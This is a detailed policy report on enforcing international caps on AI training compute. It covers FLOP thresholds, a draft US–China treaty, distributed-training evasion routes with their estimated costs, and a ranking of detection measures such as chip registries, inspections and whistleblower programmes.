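# Comparing measures to enforce limits on AI computing power against companies and states

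## What would a limit on AI training have to enforce?

A limit on AI training caps how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The idea attracts researchers and some governments because a model's abilities tend to grow with the computation used to train it, and because developers can estimate that computation before training starts, when nobody can yet confidently predict what the model will be able to do. An international limit would bind rival states that do not trust one another, along with every company on their territory, so it would need ways to detect cheating. Proposals include registers of chips, checks on where the chips are, rewards for informants and short-notice inspections. These measures differ considerably in what they would reveal and in how much they would burden people who follow the rules, and some that work against a company would fail against a government.

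### Compute and how to count it

In AI, "compute" means both the hardware that trains or runs models and the amount of work that hardware does, which causes some confusion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car travels. This amount is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A training run takes as long as its total FLOP divided by the combined speed of its chips, plus the time the chips spend waiting. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the total by ten.

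AI training runs on AI chips, processors that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, whose H100 is the common unit of comparison. One H100-equivalent is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Each H100 also has 80 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chip. The combined memory of all the chips limits the size of the model they can hold. A cluster is a set of chips that works as a single system.

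Training an AI model takes far more chips than running it. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model, called inference, only applies those weights to a new question. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. The weights of the best openly released models take up about a terabyte, and anyone can copy them.

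A limit on training therefore has a few large targets, while a limit on running models would have to cover small machine rooms everywhere. The training limit also has to come first because, Barnett argues, once a dangerous model exists, a state may find it impossible to convince its rivals that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. The weak point in this reasoning is that some models do better when they run for longer on a problem, and a cap on training FLOP does not limit that gain.

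### Why compute, and where the advantage runs out

Besides the people who build it, a model needs data, algorithms and compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing compute. Data and algorithms can be copied and e-mailed across borders, whereas chips are physical objects made by very few firms. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a seller or a state can keep chips out of someone's hands, and quantifiable, meaning that people can measure it, report it and check the report.

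A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Barnett also works. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, which requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so the bottleneck is not complete.

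All of this holds for large installations but less so for smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They call the prospects unclear at 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of governance because controls on it carry risks, including to privacy. The draft treaty's limit reaches down to 16 chips, so it gives up much of the advantage that made compute attractive to regulate.

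### Two thresholds and the arithmetic between them

A training threshold is a total in FLOP above which the law bans a training run or requires it to be monitored or reported. A registration threshold is a cluster size, measured in speed or memory, above which the owner must declare the hardware. A workable limit seems to need a training threshold to define the offence and a registration threshold to determine which machines to monitor, because inspectors can find and count chips but cannot see how many operations someone has performed with them.

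A limit on training has to fit with the size of cluster that can go unregistered. Scher and colleagues calculate how much computation 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft would leave unregistered, could do. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at twice its 16-bit speed, and chips that achieve half of their theoretical maximum. They call these settings "realistic but optimistic". The doubling and halving cancel, so each chip performs 989 trillion operations a second, and the cluster performs roughly 1.4 × 10^21 a day. It reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

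So the owner of an unregistered cluster could break the lower limit in a week, but breaking the higher one would take longer than most developers would wait. At the same rate, finishing 10^24 FLOP within a month would take about 390 chips. A developer who wanted to finish that quickly would have to hide a cluster about 24 times larger than the rule allows without a declaration, or link several small sites over a network (distributed training).

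This fit will not last without adjustment, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and Barnett reports estimates as high as sixty. Even at the slower rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about a ninth of that in two years, and the 16 chips could then train it in under three months. To keep the limit effective, regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds or stop the research that improves algorithms. Scher and colleagues would allow for lower thresholds and also try to stop the research, by banning work that advances general AI capabilities. The ban is probably the most contentious part of their plan, and they acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

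### The draft agreement

The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues expect could take decades. They describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They say their numbers are best guesses.

Under the draft treaty, training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a state would have to report the run before it starts, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either side could refuse. Above 10^24, the draft bans training except for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A separate cap of 10^23 applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained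 with more than 10^24 FLOP. The weights of many are public, so a treaty could not stop people from using those models, though it might stop large modifications.

The ban would immediately prohibit training runs as large as some that developers already carry out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit below current practice to leave a safety margin for better algorithms.

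For hardware, the central term is the covered chip cluster, which means any set of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more accelerator memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes. The memory test is meant to hinder distributed training. Chips belong to the same set if they share a site, if the links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect private individuals. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count as a covered cluster.

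Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every such cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of chip locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but the owner of a few dozen chips might have to have them moved to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors, cameras and electricity measurements would then show what the declared chips are doing, and a parallel system would track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

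A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the verification, overseen by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council would also have to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects. Taken on its own, the article on the Council would let either government block an inspection of itself. This is awkward, but it reflects which governments have the power to make such a treaty succeed or fail.

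### Thresholds already in law

Some jurisdictions have put training thresholds into law, but for a much milder purpose than limiting training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold, required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. Its threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100-equivalents and over 6,000 times the draft treaty's figure. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a 10^26 threshold, in September 2024, and a year later signed SB 53, which uses the same number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP.

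| Rule | Training threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Time for 16 H100s to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, monitoring | 10^22 | Advance report, approval, monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Draft agreement, older models | 10^23 | Ban on further training | 73 days |
| Draft agreement, all new models | 10^24 | Ban | 2 years |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, incident reports | 20 years |
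| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety disclosures, incident reports | 200 years |
| US order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Reports to the government | 200 years |

None of the laws forbids a training run because of its size. Pistillo and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Such a filter can tolerate some error, and it applies mostly to large companies that train in the open. A ban would give people a reason to hide their training runs, and it would apply at a tenth or a hundredth of the compute that triggers the current laws.

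### The state of US–China talks

No treaty with these tools exists, and nothing that Washington and Beijing had announced by early December 2026 amounts to a negotiation over one.

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI risk on and off since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a 2024 meeting in Switzerland went badly, with the Chinese delegates treating American worries about runaway AI as academic and turning the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. That November, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model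 with formidable hacking abilities, alarmed both governments.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in nearly identical wording (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive governance of AI. One of them pointed out that even the incident channel would first require each country to make its own companies report serious incidents.

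When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also said during the trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

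The two presidents may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development and would settle for an international body that sets standards. The White House has a safety accord with the leading American AI companies. The deadlines that TNOnline's *EUA* listed on 5 December concern auditors, internal controls and board reviews, and none concerns a cap on compute. Any figure for how well a treaty measure would work is therefore a forecast about an institution that does not yet exist.

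### Who would be hiding

The draft treaty binds states. It covers companies indirectly, by requiring each state to restrain any "entity within its jurisdiction". Catching violators, though, depends mainly on whether the government where they operate wants them caught.

A non-state actor is a company, group or person that acts without the protection of the government whose territory it uses. An example is a firm that buys chips through intermediaries and conceals them from its own regulator. The government can use all its powers against such a firm. Scher and colleagues mention compulsory reporting, chip distributors' sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centres and, if necessary, the police.

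A state actor is a government, or a body it shields, that hides a programme from other governments. A ministry that trains a model in a military data centre would be one. In this case, the party hiding the programme holds the same powers. Scher and colleagues concede that moving chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country sets out to undermine its own search, and they fall back on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections. Barnett adds a difficulty that arises even without cheating. A state may keep AI chips in sensitive military sites for reasons unrelated to the treaty and refuse to let a rival's inspectors in. To outsiders, this refusal would look much like one meant to hide a violation.

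State-backed companies are the hardest to classify as either companies or states. The classification depends on whether the government shields the firm from enforcement, rather than on whether it owns the firm. One government might hold shares in a firm and still admit inspectors when a treaty partner complains, while another might own nothing and quietly tell its police not to investigate. Other states may have no way to tell whether a firm is protected until they ask for access. A government might also start protecting a firm after a violation. The firm might break the limit entirely on its own, and its government, on finding out, might decide that the model is too useful to give up. A search that depended on the local police would then no longer find the chips, even if they were still in the same building.

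## How could the limit be evaded, and at what cost?

A developer who wants to train above the limit usually has to hide either the chips or what declared chips are doing. Alternatively, the developer can get a capable model without breaking any rule, by staying under the threshold or leaving the treaty's territory. A medium-sized company could use some of these routes, but others require a government's protection.

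### Routes around the limit

The most obvious way to evade the limit is to build a single large cluster and not declare it. Fast links between the chips make training efficient, but the cluster is hard to hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the institute that drafted the treaty, rules this route out at frontier scale because satellite images and power-grid monitoring would reveal the site. A company could perhaps conceal the roughly 390 chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Only a state could realistically hide tens of thousands, most likely at a military site already closed to outsiders.

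An evader could instead spread the same chips across many sites, or nodes, each below the registration threshold, and link them over the internet to exchange updates. A company could do this in ordinary commercial premises. A state could too, but it has less need to because it can protect a larger site.

A developer who owns no chips might rent them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run into smaller jobs and places them with different cloud providers, so that no provider sees a job large enough to report. This works only if the providers do not compare records. The method suits companies, and presumably also states that act through front companies.

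Most hidden clusters need chips that aren't on any register. Smuggled chips are useful because, as Barnett points out, they leave no formal records for financial investigators or supply-chain auditors to follow. A company can buy chips in small batches through intermediaries. A state can also stockpile chips legally before the treaty takes effect.

The owner of declared chips could also run a banned job on them and fool the monitoring equipment. A state is much better placed to do this than a company, because it controls the building, the staff and the power supply, while a company would have to cheat under its own government's oversight. Barnett adds that even the suspicion of such cheating could do serious damage. States that stopped trusting the monitors might have to switch their chips off and let rivals confirm it, which would lose them the economic value of running existing models.

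A developer could legally defeat the purpose of the limit by training a capable model below the threshold. Better algorithms make this possible, and an entirely new method that needs far less compute might too. Any group with enough talent could take this route.

A company or its researchers could evade the limit by moving to a country outside the treaty. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might contain a few such countries, provided they hold little hardware. He also notes that few people can advance the frontier of AI, so a secret programme that recruited them might attract attention. A state can evade the limit by refusing to join the treaty.

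The proposed measures cover these routes very unevenly. Location checks time a chip's signed replies to servers at known places. Attestation is a signed report from a chip or server on its hardware and the software it is running. In the table, "yes" means a measure would reveal or block the route if it worked as designed, and "partly" means it would do so only for some chips or in some cases.

| Route | Compute and memory thresholds | Traffic monitoring | Chip registry, location checks | Attestation | Whistleblowers | Inspections |
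|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large undeclared cluster | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many small nodes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Job split across clouds | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Smuggled or unrecorded chips | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Banned work on declared chips | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capable model below the threshold | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
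| Move outside the treaty | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Thresholds do not detect evasion by themselves, but they determine how widely an evader has to scatter the chips. The last two rows of the table are nearly empty because measures aimed at hardware do little about better algorithms or activity on foreign territory. For those, a treaty would have to rely on lower thresholds, restrictions on research, and diplomacy. The table also assumes that the host government wants to catch the evader. Rahman's own ratings cover how well each measure would work in practice against companies and against states.

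Recent engineering has changed the small-node route more than any other evasion route. Distributed training undermines the assumption behind registration thresholds that a cluster too small to register is also too small to matter.

### Why rare exchanges are enough

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and compute a gradient, which lists the direction and size of the adjustment to each weight. When several copies of a model share the work, each processes different data, and the copies then average their gradients so that they stay identical. In conventional training, the copies exchange gradients after every batch, and each gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights.

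Training a large model by exchanging full gradients at every update is impractical over a home connection. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, sending one gradient and receiving another over a 60-megabit line would take about eight days. The training run needed about 235,000 updates, so it would have lasted about 5,000 years.

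DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), introduced by Douillard and colleagues in 2023, gets around this by letting the copies work alone for longer. Every copy starts from the same weights, trains on its own data for a set number of steps and then sends only the change in its weights. The system averages these changes, applies the average to the shared weights and begins the next round. With 500 steps between exchanges, the nodes need 500 times less bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments showed only a small loss of quality at this setting.

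Waiting longer between exchanges reduces the share of time spent on them, because an exchange takes about the same time however much work came before it. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a small model across public supercomputers and found that the overhead stayed between 90 and 99 seconds per exchange while the number of steps between exchanges varied twentyfold. Distributed training was still slower in that experiment, with two sites together processing 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 192,000 for centralised training.

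Developers also shrink the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. Each takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, for a total of 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 at full precision would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each node keeps a running record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so little information is lost for good.

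Copies that train for longer between exchanges drift further apart, which makes their average less useful. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested this with eight copies on slow lines. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps between exchanges raised the share of time the chips spent working from 36 to 85 percent on a 100-megabit line. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2. An evader with slow connections would therefore have to choose between idle chips and a worse model, although drift seems to do less harm in larger models.

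Another method, pipeline parallelism, gives each node a few of the model's layers, so no node needs enough memory for the whole model. But the nodes must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, which demands more of the network. Epoch AI notes that this traffic grows in proportion to the model's width, while the computation grows with the square of the width, so the network is less of a bottleneck for large models.

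### What developers have trained this way

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one party coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute chips and nobody is in overall charge. Policy debates often conflate the two. An evader would probably use distributed training with very small sites, but most of the public evidence about small sites comes from decentralised projects.

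Large companies already link big sites. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model (a parameter is the same as a weight) in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports on a newer version of DiLoCo that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, with no loss of quality on standard tests. A treaty's inspectors could easily find sites like Nvidia's, so small sites matter more for evasion, and training runs across small sites have been much smaller. Where developers did not state the total computation for a run, the totals below use the usual rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

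| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the 10^24 ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 0.07% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 2.6% |

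The early models were poor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25 percent, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 and Consilience 24.2. The later Covenant-72B scored 67.1, slightly above the 65.6 of LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* described it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

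Covenant's network let anyone contribute chips and paid contributors through a blockchain. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, at most 20 at a time. Each trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1's chips were busy 82 percent of the time, with a model a seventh the size.

Even after compression, a node's update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to send at the upload limit of 110 megabits a second that Lidin and colleagues give. That is twice the length of the whole pause, so some of the lines were probably faster than the stated limit. If so, the run is weaker evidence about ordinary home connections than it first appears.

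Covenant-72B would also not have escaped the draft treaty. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s and just over the registration threshold. The run reached only about half of the 10^24 at which the ban begins, but it was far above the 10^22 at which the draft requires approval. It also recruited participants in public, which a secret project could hardly do. The run does show that the engineering works at close to the banned scale.

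None of the later runs in the table used more compute. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a run of only about two days that tested splitting a larger model across 48 single chips in five data centres. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, helped train over 40 days. Pluralis-8B used about a nineteenth of Covenant's compute, but it matters for enforcement because it passed 10^22 FLOP largely on hardware that a register of specialised AI chips might not list.

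There are claims of larger runs. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but a parameter count alone does not show how large a run was, as Orion shows. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that Covenant's old network, whose leading team had just walked out, planned a trillion-parameter run for May.

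In August that network released a much smaller model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 8.6 billion parameters. It averages 62.3 percent on 11 tests, against 57.6 for Covenant-72B. It came out of a contest in which participants exchanged no updates but took turns downloading the best model so far and training it further. The model changed hands this way 203 times in ten weeks. A training threshold would catch such a project only if someone added up the computing done by every successive owner.

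Later stages of development are easier to spread across separate machines than the initial training. When a model is trained to reason by trial and error, most of the compute goes to generating attempts at problems, which machines can do with little communication between them. Epoch AI cites INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped to further train a 32-billion-parameter model. The draft treaty's cap of 10^23 operations on further training of older models may therefore be harder to enforce than its cap on training new ones.

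Epoch AI estimates that volunteer networks' largest training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but were still about a thousand times smaller at the end of 2025. It thinks they could grow another 30- to 3,000-fold but doubts they will catch up this decade. It sees the number of chips volunteers can gather, rather than bandwidth, as the obstacle. An evader with money would instead have to buy chips without anyone noticing.

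Kryś and colleagues worry more about control than secrecy. If a network has no central coordinator, a government that wants to stop a training run, or stop people using the resulting model, has nobody to serve with an order. They note that no network is fully decentralised yet, although some developers are aiming for it. They also expect capable models to reach more people, which they see as partly a benefit because it could spread power more widely and let owners of private data contribute to training without handing over the data. Enforcement against small nodes would also affect these people. However, they stress that low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a model needs. Controls on chip supply therefore remain effective.

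### What a hidden run would cost

Rahman estimates the cost for a well-resourced developer whose sites each stay within 16 H100-equivalents and communicate over 100-megabit lines. The model starts from raw compute, the operations that the chips actually spend on training, and multiplies it by an efficiency factor η between 0 and 1:

C_local = C_raw × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

C_local is the compute that a single well-connected cluster would have needed for the same training. The first factor, η_H, accounts for drift between exchanges, which causes a loss of 2 to 10 percent. The factor for compression, η_comp, accounts for a loss of about 1 percent, a figure Rahman takes from Covenant-72B. Most of the loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. The factor for this, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. Rahman compares two copies to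 walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. The last factor applies only when the developer splits a model across sites.

A further penalty, χ, applies to models that are too small for their training budget. Each amount of compute has an optimal balance between model size and training data, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. Small sites have limited memory, so an evader tends to train a small model on far more data than is optimal. Multiplying C_local by χ gives the compute an unconstrained developer would need to make an equally good model.

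| Target (FLOP) | Sites | η | χ | Equivalent unconstrained run (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The costs are the prices of the chips, roughly doubled to cover the servers and networks around them. Electricity and staff come on top.

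The training run in the first row hardly needs distributed training, since one unregistered cluster could nearly complete it in two years and two clusters could finish it in that time. A small, patient company could therefore evade the draft's ban. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 multiplies the cost by 19, and going from there to 10^26 multiplies it by more than 120. Few organisations other than large technology companies and states could spend $3.8 billion on hardware, and fewer could do so without being noticed.

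Rahman estimates that a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about three times as much when distributed across sites as in a single cluster. On the same assumptions, about 200 H100s in one building could complete the run in the same time for roughly $10 million. Rahman does not consider the extra cost a serious obstacle, which seems right for a developer who wants the model badly enough. The threefold estimate assumes a registration threshold based on computing speed alone. Each of the 34 sites would have 2,304 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Rahman recommends limiting unregistered sites to 1,280 gigabytes, which he estimates would raise the cost of distributed training by about half.

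A hidden run can cross a legal threshold without matching the frontier. Rahman concludes that hidden runs could produce models as capable as current frontier ones, but the quality-adjusted figures do not really support this. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets the equivalent of a well-balanced run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a third of its estimate for GPT-5. Rahman argues that χ is too harsh, since developers often deliberately train small models on extra data to make them cheaper to run. This is a fair point about moderate overtraining, but the model in the last row is trained on 51 times as much data as the best balance would give it. Even so, a run equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would produce a better model than GPT-4 if it used today's methods, so the shortfall is no reason for regulators to relax.

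### How long a hidden run could last

All these costs depend on how long the evader is willing to train, because twice the time does the work of twice the chips. Rahman sets the limit at 740 days, using a formula from Epoch AI. Suppose that chips, algorithms and budgets together improve at a rate g. If a run has to finish on a given date, its compute grows with its length T, but a longer run must start earlier, with worse technology and less money, which reduces its value by a factor of e^(−gT). The product T × e^(−gT) is largest when T = 1/g. A developer who trains for longer than that would have done better to wait. Hence

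T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three rates are for hardware, software and investment.

The formula uses the natural logarithm of each annual growth multiple. At present, chips deliver 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, algorithms become three times as efficient, and spending on the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold. The logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or about four and a half months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6 percent in hardware, 50 percent in software and 3 percent in investment. The logarithms then add up to 0.493, so T is 2.03 years, or 740 days.

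Software makes up more than four fifths of the treaty figure, so the 740 days depend mainly on a guess about how well the ban on research would work. Rahman drew the growth rates from correspondence with the people who drafted the treaty. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while hardware and investment slowed as planned, the limit would be about ten months. If software progress stopped completely, it would be more than eleven years. The more the treaty slows research, the longer a hidden run can usefully take, which is an awkward consequence for the treaty's designers.

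Longer runs are riskier because each additional month gives informants and investigators another chance to discover them. Rahman acknowledges this but replies that even in six months the configurations would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". That cannot be right for the cheapest ones. The costs in the table assume the full 740 days, and in six months the two-site configuration would reach only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of its target. To reach the target in six months, an evader would need more than four times as many chips. At the 10^24 level, that would probably still cost less than $10 million, so Rahman's broader point holds, but at 10^26 the extra cost would be many billions of dollars.

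### How far the estimates can be trusted

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. By his own account, his conclusions extrapolate to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provides one check beyond the fitted range. It achieved almost ten times the compression Rahman had originally assumed, with negligible loss of quality, which favours evasion. However, it used no more than 20 copies at once. Nobody has published a comparable test with hundreds of copies, where Rahman's model predicts the heaviest losses.

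Those loss estimates may be too high. Epoch AI, using the same scaling experiments, finds that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the compute. It extrapolates this to a sixfold loss at 10,000 nodes. The same rule would give a twofold loss at 34 nodes and about 3.5-fold at 625, while Rahman's efficiency factors imply losses of 2.7-fold and more than sixfold at those sizes. If Epoch AI's simple extrapolation is more accurate, the middle rows of the table overstate what an evader would have to pay.

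The $3.8 billion estimate for 10^26 is the least certain. It assumes that the developer splits each copy of the model between two sites, and the published numbers imply that the 75,000 chips then achieve less than 3 percent of their theoretical speed, compared with about 40 percent in the smaller configurations. Presumably the chips spend most of their time waiting for the network. Cruz reports about 31 percent during training for Orion-100B, which split its model 16 ways, though over lines roughly ten times as fast as those Rahman assumes. Faster lines or better compression could therefore make the estimate much lower. The estimate could also be too low. Rahman finds that the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-node network falls by 49 percent when the model is split into eight stages, under pessimistic assumptions about compression.

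A shortage of data might stop such a run before a shortage of money does. Rahman acknowledges that the largest configurations need more text than anyone has collected from the open web, and mentions tens of trillions of tokens. The 10^26 row implies far more, because a model with 180 billion parameters would have to process about 235 trillion tokens to use that much raw compute. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives a little over 30 trillion for Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the largest models with known details. The evader would have to repeat the same text several times, with diminishing returns.

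The estimated penalty for badly proportioned models is also extrapolated from runs of up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman says it could be too high or too low. These doubts matter little for the $1.6 million case, which involves two copies of a 91-billion-parameter model, not much larger than Covenant-72B, on sites that the draft treaty would leave unregistered.

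## How does the published ranking score each measure?

After estimating what a hidden run would cost, Rahman compares ways to catch one. In an appendix, he rates six measures by how well they would work against non-state actors and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the paper and five others to a workshop on AI governance in Seoul in July, according to its *Summary* (2026).

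| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against state actors | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory threshold (1,280 gigabytes) | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
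| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A bandwidth cap would limit internet speeds so that scattered sites could not exchange updates fast enough to train a model together. Traffic monitoring would be used to detect these exchanges.

### What the ratings leave undefined

The ratings are Rahman's own judgements. He gives a short argument for each measure but does not define the levels or attach numbers to them, so "High" could mean that a measure stops nine evaders in ten or six in ten. His simulator is directly relevant to only two of the six measures, bandwidth caps and the memory threshold, because those change what a run costs. The other four work by exposing the evader, and the simulator does not model exposure.

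Rahman does not define the two kinds of actor either. His cost estimates concern "a well-resourced AI developer", which could be a company or a government laboratory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) distinguishes secret state programmes with competent security, established AI companies that generally obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) separates commercial firms, well-resourced non-state actors and nation states. An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), focuses mainly on well-resourced states and leaves the sorting of measures by adversary to later research. Rahman's two columns begin that sorting, but rather coarsely.

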